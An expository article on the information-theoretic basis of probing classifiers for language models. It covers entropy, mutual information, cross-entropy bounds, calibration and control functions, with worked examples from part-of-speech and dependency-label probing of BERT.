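# Information-theoretic foundations of probing and usable information

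## Probes, entropy and mutual information

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from the vectors a neural network computes for that input. Most probing work comes from natural language processing, where the network is usually a language model and the property is something a linguist could annotate, such as a word's part of speech or a verb's tense. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. By the end of 2016, other groups had applied it to sentence vectors, translation systems and image models. Neuroscientists similarly train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, then use them to decode from new activity what a person was looking at or doing, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes.

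BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each word of a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, none of which is labelled "noun" or "past tense". Probing is appealing because it offers a way to learn what these numbers encode. If a classifier can predict part of speech from them with 97% accuracy, they must contain information about part of speech.

It is harder to say what the 97% means. Belinkov found that researchers take a good score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these words. Some take a poor score to mean that the property is absent, others only that it is not there in a usable form. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also questioned whether a good score shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure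 or just that the probe has learned the task from its own training data. Information theory could help because it has an exact definition of how much one variable reveals about another.

### How a probing experiment runs

Hewitt and Liang's own part-of-speech experiment is a typical case. Their network was ELMo, a language model from 2018, and their labelled data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags (NN for a singular noun, VB for a verb in its base form, and so on). The procedure goes like this:

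1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay as they are for the whole experiment.
2. Run the labelled sentences through it and record the vector for each word at one chosen layer.
3. Pair each vector with the word's tag. This gives an ordinary supervised dataset, with vectors as inputs and tags as labels.
4. Train the probe on the pairs from the training sentences (39,832 of them here). The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function: softmax(Ah + b).
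5. Test the probe on sentences that played no part in its training.

The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%.

X is the input text, R = φ(X) is its representation, and Y is the property. Given a vector r, the probe q assigns a probability q(y | r) to each label y. This notation is close to that of *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). The final score depends on more than R. Belinkov lists four ingredients: the probe, the dataset used to train and test it, the original network, and the data used to train that network. Some studies also search over many probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes for every estimate, kept the one that did best on a validation set, and reported its result on a separate test set.

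A part-of-speech probe of this kind receives only the vector of a single word. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of *love*, which can be a noun or a verb depending on the rest of the sentence (it is a noun in "love is blind"). If a probe labels such words correctly more often than it would by always guessing each word's most frequent tag, the vector must contain some information about the neighbouring words.

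### Accuracy and cross-entropy

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the probe's most probable label is correct. It is almost impossible to interpret without something to compare it to. Belinkov illustrates this with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8, asking whether that is high or low.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) describes probing word vectors for grammatical attributes such as number and tense. The vectors came from BERT and from fastText, an older system with one vector per word. Averaged over attributes, the Latin probes scored slightly over 65%, about the same as always guessing the most common value of each attribute. An information measure on the same probes was roughly zero, and the researchers gave that measure priority in their analysis.

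Reporting the majority baseline next to the accuracy would have caught the Latin problem. It would not bring back the other thing that accuracy throws away, which is the probe's confidence. A probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% earn the same credit. Errors all count the same too, whether the correct tag came a close second or the probe had all but ruled it out. Cross-entropy keeps these distinctions. Over N test examples it is

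cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | rᵢ),

the average negative log-probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A correct label with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/100 costs 6.6 bits. Lower is better. Cross-entropy is also the usual training loss for a probe, so the researcher has it to hand anyway.

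How far can the two measures drift apart? Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, worked out limits. Take a probe with accuracy a on C labels that never gives a correct label less than probability ε. Its cross-entropy must lie between

(1 − a) log₂ 2 and a log₂ C + (1 − a) log₂(1/ε).

With 45 tags, 97.2% accuracy and ε = 0.01, that is anywhere from 0.03 to 5.5 bits. A probe would reach the top of the range if it spread its probability almost evenly over all 45 tags but still put the correct one barely ahead nearly every time. Choi and colleagues concede that such extremes are unlikely in practice and think accuracy mostly works as a stand-in. Still, the guarantee is very weak, and a small example below shows that accuracy can miss a real difference even without such extreme probes.

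### Entropy and conditional entropy

The entropy of Y is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone has observed anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels and p(y) is the true frequency of each. It is zero when one label is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ C, when all C labels are equally likely. One way to think of it is as the lowest cross-entropy open to a forecaster who has the label frequencies and no other clue. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, with 16 part-of-speech tags, H(Y) is 3.61 bits. Sixteen equally common tags would give 4.

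Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once R is available, averaged over the values R can take:

H(Y | R) = Σ p(r) H(Y | R = r).

Here H(Y | R = r) is the ordinary entropy formula with p(y | r) in place of p(y).

Now suppose that *love* is a noun in 75% of its occurrences and a verb in the other 25%. Suppose also that half of all occurrences follow a determiner or possessive (*the*, *my*) and are always nouns, while the other half are split evenly between nouns and verbs.

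| Word before *love* | Share of occurrences | Noun | Verb | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the*, *my* and the like | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| anything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| all occurrences together | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0.811 bits |

Without the cue, the entropy is 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits. With the cue, it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. So the cue removes 0.311 bits of uncertainty, about 38% of the original entropy.

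The cue does not change accuracy. Without it, the best policy is to always guess "noun", which is right 75% of the time. With it, the best policy is always right in the first half of cases and right half the time in the second, which is again 75% overall. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the preceding word is useless for tagging *love*.

In the table, uncertainty rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit when the cue is missing. A particular observation can leave an observer less sure than before, although extra information cannot raise entropy on average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* shows this with the same numbers, using a variable that equals 1 when at least one of two fair coins lands heads.

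### KL divergence and mutual information

A probe's probabilities are rarely the true ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the cost of the mismatch. For a true distribution p and a model q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. For example, a probe without the cue might give "noun" a probability of 0.99 at every occurrence of *love*. Its accuracy is 75%, the highest possible without the cue, and its cross-entropy is 1.67 bits. Of these, 0.81 bits are the entropy, which no choice of probabilities could avoid. The other 0.86 bits are the divergence, which comes from the probe's overconfidence. The divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, which is one reason not to think of it as a distance. Swapping p and q in this example reduces it to 0.35 bits.

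Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from observing R:

I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

An equivalent definition uses the divergence. It compares the joint distribution of R and Y with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(R;Y) = D( p(r, y) ‖ p(r) p(y) ).

For *love*, with the cue as R, both formulas give 0.311 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y provides as much information about R as R does about Y. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it never exceeds H(Y). *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides it by H(Y) and reports a percentage, which makes properties with different entropies easier to compare. For *love*, the mutual information between the cue and Y is 38% of H(Y).

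Pimentel and colleagues treat mutual information as the natural way to formalize what people already meant when they asked how much a representation encodes about a property. Belinkov likewise describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information I(R;Y), and *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) repeats this description when introducing its own probes. Probing can only estimate this quantity because its definition uses the true distribution p(y | r), while an experimenter has only a finite sample and a probe's approximation q(y | r).

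One theorem about mutual information matters more for probing than any other. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with another variable. For an input X, a property Y and any function φ,

I(φ(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The cue in the *love* example is such a function, because it records only whether the preceding word is a determiner or possessive. The full word must therefore carry at least the same 0.311 bits about the tag. In real English it would carry more, because *to love* is usually a verb and *of love* a noun, and the cue does not distinguish *to* from *of*.

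These definitions ignore how hard it is to predict Y from R. A probe should therefore measure either the information about Y present in R, which is I(R;Y), or the information that a particular kind of probe can extract. Pimentel and colleagues chose the first, while Hewitt and colleagues chose the second and used V-information, which measures what a limited decoder can extract.

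## How a probe's cross-entropy bounds mutual information

In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues proposed treating every probing experiment as an attempt to estimate I(R;Y). This works because, averaged over the true distribution, using a probe's approximation q(y | r) in place of the unknown p(y | r) can underestimate the information but never overestimate it.

### Deriving the bound

The starting point is the conditional entropy, written as an average over pairs (r, y) from the true distribution:

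H(Y | R) = −E[log₂ p(y | r)].

Multiplying and dividing by the probe's probability inside the logarithm changes nothing:

H(Y | R) = −E[log₂ ( q(y | r) × p(y | r) / q(y | r) )].

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this splits in two:

H(Y | R) = −E[log₂ q(y | r)] − E[log₂ ( p(y | r) / q(y | r) )].

The first term is the probe's cross-entropy. The second is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, averaged over representations. Moving it to the other side gives

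cross-entropy = H(Y | R) + E[D( p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r) )].

A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y | R). Since I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R), it follows that

I(R;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy,

and the shortfall is exactly the expected divergence.

In the *love* example, knowing whether a determiner or possessive came before the word removed 0.311 bits of uncertainty about its tag. Suppose a probe that receives this cue gives "noun" a probability of 90% after a determiner or possessive and 60% elsewhere, when the true figures are 100% and 50%. Its cross-entropy is 0.591 bits, against a conditional entropy of 0.5. The bound is then 0.811 − 0.591 = 0.220 bits, which is below the true 0.311 bits by the divergence, 0.091 bits. A bad enough probe can push the bound below zero. The probe that answered "noun" with 99% confidence every time had a cross-entropy of 1.67 bits, which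 gives a bound of −0.86 bits. This bound is correct but useless, because mutual information is never negative.

Machine-learning researchers know this inequality as the Barber–Agakov bound. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, derived it for noisy channels, where an encoder turns a message into a signal and a decoder tries to recover the message. They could adjust both the encoder and the decoder, whereas a probing experiment freezes the encoder, which is the language model, and trains only the decoder. In one application that closely resembles probing, several mobile phone users each send one bit to a base station at the same time, so the entropy of the message is one bit per user. Barber and Agakov ranked linear decoders by the bound each one reached, and a standard decoder did worse than one they had optimised.

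### Which probe to use

For a given representation, H(Y) and H(Y | R) are fixed, so only the divergence changes from probe to probe. The probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy therefore gives the tightest bound on the mutual information, regardless of how many parameters it has. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. The usual advice at the time was to prefer simple probes, in case a powerful one learned the task by itself. They argued that this worry rests on a false dichotomy when the goal is to estimate mutual information, because a probe that learns the task from R can use only information that R contains.

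Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, disagreed. They rearranged the same identity:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(R;Y) + expected divergence.

A low cross-entropy can thus come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that fits the true distribution well. They matched these causes to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations for a high probing score, and argued that the dichotomy is real after all. They also called cross-entropy an insufficient criterion for picking a probe. This objection fails for a single representation, because the other two terms stay constant and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest divergence. The objection does matter when a researcher compares two representations, since both terms may then differ.

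The score has to come from new data. A large probe can memorise its training labels and reach a training cross-entropy of zero, from which the formula would "prove" that R determines every label. On unseen words, overfitting raises the cross-entropy and lowers the bound. So "Bigger Probes are Better", the heading Pimentel and colleagues gave this argument, is a little too strong. A bigger probe is better if it predicts held-out examples better. (Whether information content is what a probe ought to measure is another matter, and most objections to large probes start there.)

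*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies the bound to representations of several objects at once and compares linear, quadratic, deep and attention-based probes on test loss. For a property with many parts, it uses a sequence of probes. The first predicts the first object from the representation, the second predicts the second object from the representation and the first object, and so on. The sum of their cross-entropies is an upper bound on the conditional entropy of the whole set.

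### English part of speech, worked through

Pimentel and colleagues tested their method on a multilingual version of BERT. The model splits some words into pieces, so they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word. The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in many languages annotated with a shared set of tags.

Each probe was a neural network in which every hidden layer had half as many units as the one before. Random search set the number of layers, the width and the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). The estimate of H(Y | R) was the test cross-entropy of the best of the 50 probes. The estimate of H(Y) was a plug-in estimate, computed by putting each tag's observed frequency into the entropy formula as if it were the tag's true probability.

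The English data had 203,762 training words and 24,958 test words. The test cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, against an H(Y) of 3.61, so

I(R;Y) ≥ 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits,

or 94% of the entropy of the tags. The other 0.23 bits may be ambiguity that the vector leaves open, or they may be the probe's own error, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Since mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), the true value lies between 3.38 and 3.61 bits if both estimates are accurate. The range is wider when data are scarce: in Marathi, with only 2,997 training words, it spans 0.76 bits.

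### Overconfident probes

Part of the divergence can come from a probe's confidence, even when the probe has found all the available information. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a probe is right 90% of the time for each label but always assigns its choice a probability of 99%. Lowering that probability to 90% changes no predictions, but it raises the lower bound on mutual information from about 0.32 to 0.53 bits.

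| | Overconfident probe | Recalibrated probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the chosen label | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.677 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Lower bound on I(R;Y) | 0.323 bits | 0.531 bits |

Overconfidence hid 0.208 bits, almost two fifths of what the probe had actually extracted.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, work with a decomposition that makes this precise. Cross-entropy is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The calibration error is the divergence between the probabilities a classifier states and the label frequencies that actually occur when it states them. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who observes only the classifier's output and interprets it correctly. In the notation used here it is H(Y | q(R)), where q(R) is the probe's whole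 list of probabilities. A perfectly recalibrated probe would therefore give the bound

H(Y) − H(Y | q(R)) = I(q(R);Y).

Because q(R) is a function of R, this is at most I(R;Y) by the data-processing inequality. Recalibration can tighten the bound but cannot push it above I(R;Y). *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) gives the example of squaring a calibrated classifier's output. The result is no longer a calibrated probability, but taking the square root recovers the original, so no information is lost.

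The usual remedy is temperature scaling. It raises every probability to a power β and rescales the results to sum to one:

q_β(y | r) = q(y | r)^β / Σ q(y′ | r)^β.

A β below 1 flattens the probabilities; in the example above, β = 0.48 turns 0.99 into 0.90. Researchers choose β by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data. The operation is reversible, so it does not change the refinement error. Any real drop in cross-entropy is therefore a drop in calibration error, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes for two labels.

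Probes are likely candidates for this treatment because they often pass over a small dataset many times. Berta and colleagues describe how a network that already separates the training classes well tends to lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. It is then overconfident on new data, even though its ability to tell the classes apart may still be improving. Stopping at the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise that leaves some calibration error and misses some refinement. They suggest stopping where the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest. In image classification, this gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping followed by the same scaling. On tabular data, it helped for most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results for smaller ones were noisier.

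They did not test linguistic probes, but the same logic applies to choosing among 50 of them. Ranking the candidates by raw validation loss, as Pimentel and colleagues did, can discard a probe that extracted more information but was overconfident. Avoiding this requires extra held-out data for calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that if the calibration set is so small that it contains no misclassified example, the fit pushes the classifier towards complete certainty. A probe with 97% accuracy would classify 50 independent calibration words without an error about one time in five.

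### Errors in the two estimates

The inequality concerns the expected cross-entropy over the whole true distribution. A test set gives only an average over the words that happen to be in it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a confidence interval for the difference. If the loss on a single example never exceeds F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test average over N independent examples lies within

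F × √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of the expected value. For a probe that never gives a tag less than one chance in a thousand, F is about 10 bits. With the 24,958 English test words and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.09 bits, which lowers the guaranteed information from 3.38 to 3.29 bits. With the 412 test words available for Marathi it would be 0.67 bits.

This interval makes no assumption about how the losses vary, so it is usually wider than necessary. It does assume that the examples are independent, which words from the same sentence are not. A single test score without a margin is not a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information, because it only estimates such a bound and can exceed the true value by chance. The separate validation set matters for the same reason, since picking the best of 50 probes by their test scores would favour a probe whose score was inflated by chance.

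H(Y) is also an estimate, and plug-in estimates tend to be too low when the sample is small relative to the number of possible values. With 16 tags and 200,000 words, the expected error is below a ten-thousandth of a bit. The error is much larger for entropies conditioned on the word's identity, because a word that occurs once in the corpus has only one observed tag, and the plug-in method assigns it zero uncertainty however ambiguous it is. Pimentel and colleagues used this method to estimate that 0.26 bits of uncertainty about an English tag remain once the word is known, and they warned readers not to treat such figures as good approximations.

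If the estimate of H(Y) is too high, the computed bound can exceed the true mutual information, while an estimate that is too low only loosens the bound. Researchers could overestimate H(Y) if they counted tags in one kind of text and tested the probe on another with a less varied mix of tags, because they would then be subtracting a cross-entropy from the entropy of a different distribution.

### Comparing two representations

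Most probing papers want to know which of two layers or models contains more information about a property. The bound answers this badly. Write B₁ and B₂ for the two lower bounds and D₁ and D₂ for the expected divergences of the two probes. Then

I(R₁;Y) − I(R₂;Y) = (B₁ − B₂) + (D₁ − D₂).

The last bracket can be positive or negative, and as Zhu and Rudzicz point out, nobody can compute it. The difference between two lower bounds is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difference in information. In several of the eleven languages they tested, Pimentel and colleagues got a higher estimate for context-free word vectors than for BERT, although their theory implies that the context-free vectors can't contain more information.

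In *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, Han, Lee and Lee (2026) trained probes to predict phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) from three speech networks that received noisy recordings. They subtracted each probe's cross-entropy from the entropy of the phonemes and found that the difference was largest in the upper layers. For the eleventh layer, it was about 3% higher in one network, WavLM, than in another, HuBERT. WavLM may contain more phonetic information in that layer, or the probe may have fitted its vectors better.

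Han and colleagues then trained a weighted mixture of layers to maximise the bound, and fed this mixture to a system that removes noise from speech. For HuBERT, the bound was 6% higher than with weights trained for sound quality, and a speech recogniser's word error rate on the cleaned audio fell from 6.63% to 6.09%. For the third network, wav2vec 2, the bound was 8% higher, but the error rate rose from 6.25% to 6.49%.

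No representation can contain more information about the tags than their entropy, H(Y), which is 3.61 bits for the English tags. BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits, so, sampling error aside, no other representation of those words can contain over 0.23 bits more than BERT's.

### Why labels make the problem easier

Estimating mutual information is considered difficult, especially for continuous variables with many dimensions. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), most tests of neural estimators have used artificial data with around ten dimensions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. A part-of-speech probe avoids most of the difficulty because it doesn't have to model how those vectors are distributed. It models only the probability of each label given the vector, which for English means 16 probabilities, and the entropy of the labels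 is calculated from their counts. High dimensionality then only makes the label probabilities harder to learn from few examples.

Replacing the label with a second vector removes this advantage. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, note that the entropy of a high-dimensional variable is often unknown, and without it researchers cannot evaluate the Barber–Agakov bound. Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, faced this problem when they probed BERT for whole parse trees. They converted each tree into continuous vectors and trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between these vectors and BERT's. To interpret the result, they placed it on a scale between the estimate for random vectors and the estimate for the tree vectors paired with themselves. Because a continuous variable has infinite mutual information with itself, they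 added a little noise to make the top of the scale finite.

Mutual information is also harder to estimate when it is large. McAllester and Stratos estimated about 120 bits between pairs of related news articles. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports tests in which estimates levelled off when the true value was high, and methods that assume nothing about the distribution needed exponentially more samples as the information grew. A label with sixteen possible tags, by contrast, carries at most 4 bits. Because I(R;Y) ≤ H(Y), an imperfect probe's bound is too low by at most the probe's cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits means an error of at most 0.23 bits.

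## Control functions and the information gained from context

BERT's vectors remove at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags. Much of this could come from knowing which word a vector stands for. *The* is nearly always a determiner and *dog* nearly always a noun, so giving each word its usual tag would get most tags right without any context. When Pimentel and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, the bound was 3.22 bits, 0.16 lower than with BERT's contextual vectors.

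Probing studies have used many other points of comparison. Belinkov lists always guessing the most common label and probing a copy of the network with random weights, since a probe can still decode a good deal from that copy's vectors. Some studies also compare the score with a ceiling, such as the performance of humans or of a model trained specifically for the task. Pimentel and colleagues wanted a baseline they could define in information-theoretic terms, and called it a control function.

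### Reducing a vector to its word

A control function c is any function applied to the representation R. By the data-processing inequality, c(R) cannot contain more information about Y than R does. The researcher chooses c to remove one kind of information, and the resulting loss of information about Y measures how much that kind contributed. The idea came from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which randomise the labels and leave the representation unchanged.

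Pimentel and colleagues used type-level controls, which remove context. A word type is a dictionary-like entry such as *love*, and its tokens are its individual occurrences in a text. The control maps a contextual vector to its word type, then looks up a vector shared by every token of that type. Researchers don't have to build the first mapping, because they already know which word each vector came from. The mapping only has to exist, which it does if BERT never produces the same vector for two different words.

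The gain is the information lost when the control replaces R:

gain = I(R;Y) − I(c(R);Y) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R).

The label entropy H(Y) cancels, so errors in estimating it do not affect the gain.

In the *love* example, knowing whether a determiner or possessive came before the word gives a gain of 0.311 bits. For a whole corpus, the gain is an average over all tokens. If one token in ten were as ambiguous as *love* and all the others had only one possible tag, the same kind of cue would add 0.031 bits per token, even if the tags had an entropy of several bits.

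### Why the gain is a conditional mutual information

The conditional mutual information I(R;Y | c(R)) is the further reduction in uncertainty about Y from R for someone who already has c(R):

I(R;Y | c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R, c(R)).

Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so having both is no better than having R alone, and H(Y | R, c(R)) = H(Y | R). Substituting this gives

I(R;Y | c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R),

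which is the gain. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so neither is the true gain.

The middle step requires c(R) to be a function of R. Suppose instead that the baseline were a recording of someone reading the sentence aloud and that Y were the emphasis on each word. The recording could contain more information about Y than the text representation does, and the difference between the two mutual informations would be negative even though the text might still add something to the recording. (Hewitt and colleagues later avoided this restriction by giving the baseline to both probes.)

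### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each language they trained separate probes on BERT's vectors and on the control vectors, then subtracted one test cross-entropy from the other:

estimated gain = cross-entropy from c(R) − cross-entropy from R.

They did this for two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on, and predicts the grammatical relation between them. This task should depend more on context than part-of-speech tagging does, because the same word can have different relations in different sentences. For example, *love* is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love".

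| Language | Training words (part of speech) | Part-of-speech gain over fastText | Dependency-label gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 bits (−2.0%) | 0.13 bits (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
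| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

For part of speech, the gain was positive in five languages and negative in six, though in Telugu it was practically zero. For dependency labels, it was positive in every language and largest in English, at 0.55 bits. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline.

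That wording is slightly misleading because the percentages are shares of the label entropy. For English dependency labels, the bound was 4.03 bits with BERT and 3.48 with fastText. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the label entropy, but it makes BERT's bound about 16% higher than fastText's. Context also removed more than half of the uncertainty left by the control, since the cross-entropy was 1.00 bits for the fastText probe and 0.45 for the BERT probe. A reader who sees only "12%" could easily underestimate what context contributes.

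### Gains that cannot be right

Six of the part-of-speech gains are below zero, which is impossible for the true gain. As in any comparison of two lower bounds, the error is the difference between the probes' expected divergences, D₁ for BERT and D₂ for the control:

true gain = estimated gain + D₁ − D₂.

In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so D₁ must exceed D₂ by at least 0.13 bits. D₂ cannot be negative either, so D₁ must be at least 0.13 bits. Leaving sampling noise aside, this means that over a third of the BERT probe's cross-entropy of 0.36 bits was the probe's error.

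The noise may not be negligible. For the 10,023 Turkish test words, McAllester and Stratos's cautious interval gives a margin of about 0.14 bits on each cross-entropy, under the same assumptions as for English. Much of the noise probably cancels, because both probes were tested on the same words. The accuracies, 92% for BERT and 95% for fastText, are consistent with the sign of the gain.

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to finite training data. The BERT probe has to learn which aspects of a contextual vector identify the word, while the fastText probe gets the same vector every time a word appears. A shortage of data does not fully explain the results, since Marathi had the fewest training words and a positive gain, while Finnish had over 160,000 and a negative one.

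Results for other controls suggest that the estimated gain depends heavily on the choice of word vector. Pimentel and colleagues also gave each word its own arbitrary vector, which they either adjusted while training the probe (the one-hot control) or left fixed (the random control). As long as no two words share a vector, fastText and both of these controls identify the word perfectly, so the true gain over all three is the same. The estimated gains for English were 0.16 bits over fastText, 0.41 over one-hot vectors and 0.48 over random ones. The differences must come from the probes and the sample. An arbitrary vector doesn't help a probe tag a word that never occurred in training, but fastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters, so a probe can guess a new word's tag from a familiar ending.

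Some of the estimated positive gains are also impossibly large. The true gain cannot exceed H(Y | word), the uncertainty that remains once the word is known, and the fastText probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on this. In Turkish that cross-entropy is 0.23 bits, but the estimated gain over one-hot vectors is 0.52, more than twice the bound. In English the bound is 0.39 bits, just below the one-hot estimate of 0.41. Positive estimates should therefore be treated with as much suspicion as negative ones, particularly when the control vectors are hard for a probe to learn from.

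Pimentel and colleagues showed that the true gain lies between the estimated gain minus the divergence D₂ and the estimated gain plus the divergence D₁. Training each probe as well as possible therefore narrows the range from both sides. But neither divergence is known, and they admitted that they had no remedy for negative estimates.

### What perfect probes would measure

Perfect probes would remove these errors, but Pimentel and colleagues argued that the result would then no longer be about BERT. If each contextual vector is unique, it identifies the whole sentence as well as the word, so it contains exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does. The gain becomes

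I(sentence;Y) − I(word;Y) = I(sentence;Y | word),

the amount that the rest of the sentence reveals about the tag of a word one already knows. BERT does not appear in this formula. Another network whose vectors were also unique would have the same gain, however well or badly it had been trained. As they put it, a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

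The small gains are plausible as a measurement of language. Most words have one usual part of speech, so context can add little information about it. Pimentel and colleagues estimated from corpus counts that, in Turkish, knowing a word leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech and 0.54 bits about its dependency label. Such counts tend to underestimate the uncertainty, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

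A few months later, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, took the small gains as a sign that the tasks were too easy. Looking up a word's label in the training data gave the correct part of speech for 72% to 87% of words in five languages, and the correct dependency label for 58% to 68%. They proposed full dependency parsing instead, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. They scored each representation by the accuracy its probes reached at different levels of complexity. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly behind in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). A harder task leaves more uncertainty for context to resolve, so the true gain is larger relative to the probes' errors, though even with perfect probes the gain would still be a property of language.

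Researchers make the same comparison with current models, often measuring accuracy instead of bits. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of three levels of emphasis each word received in recordings of English audiobooks. On Qwen3.8 27B, the probes reached 66.7% accuracy with the best contextual layer and 62.9% with the embedding layer, which encodes words without context. Always guessing each word's most common level gave 62.0%.

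They also compared tokens of the same word directly, using 948 word types that were emphasised in some places and not in others. For each type, they measured how often the probe gave an emphasised token a higher probability of emphasis than an unemphasised one. The average was 0.69 for the contextual probe and 0.52 for the embedding layer, where chance is 0.5. The contextual vectors therefore clearly contain information beyond the word's identity, which is easy to miss when the difference in accuracy is only four points.

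### Randomising labels or representations

A control can also randomise the labels. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, when they probed the language model Llama-3-8B for part of speech. They gave each word type a random tag to see how much the probe could memorise, and separately probed the model's context-free embeddings.

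Zhu and Rudzicz argued in 2020 that the two approaches are equivalent as ways to choose a probe. They compared differences in cross-entropy. Write Y′ for the randomised label, R′ for the randomised representation and D₃ for the expected divergence of the probe that predicts Y′. Expanding each cross-entropy as entropy minus mutual information plus divergence gives

randomised labels: I(R;Y) − I(R;Y′) + H(Y′) − H(Y) + D₃ − D₁,

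randomised representations: I(R;Y) − I(R′;Y) + D₂ − D₁.

If the randomisation is complete, Y′ is independent of R and R′ is independent of Y, so I(R;Y′) and I(R′;Y) are zero. The best a probe can do in either control is then to learn how common each label is, and D₂ and D₃ measure only how well it has done that. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore dismissed the remaining differences as irrelevant, since they depend on the label distributions and the randomisation. The term that matters in both criteria is D₁, the probe's error on the real task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) accordingly describes the equivalence as holding "under idealized randomization assumptions".

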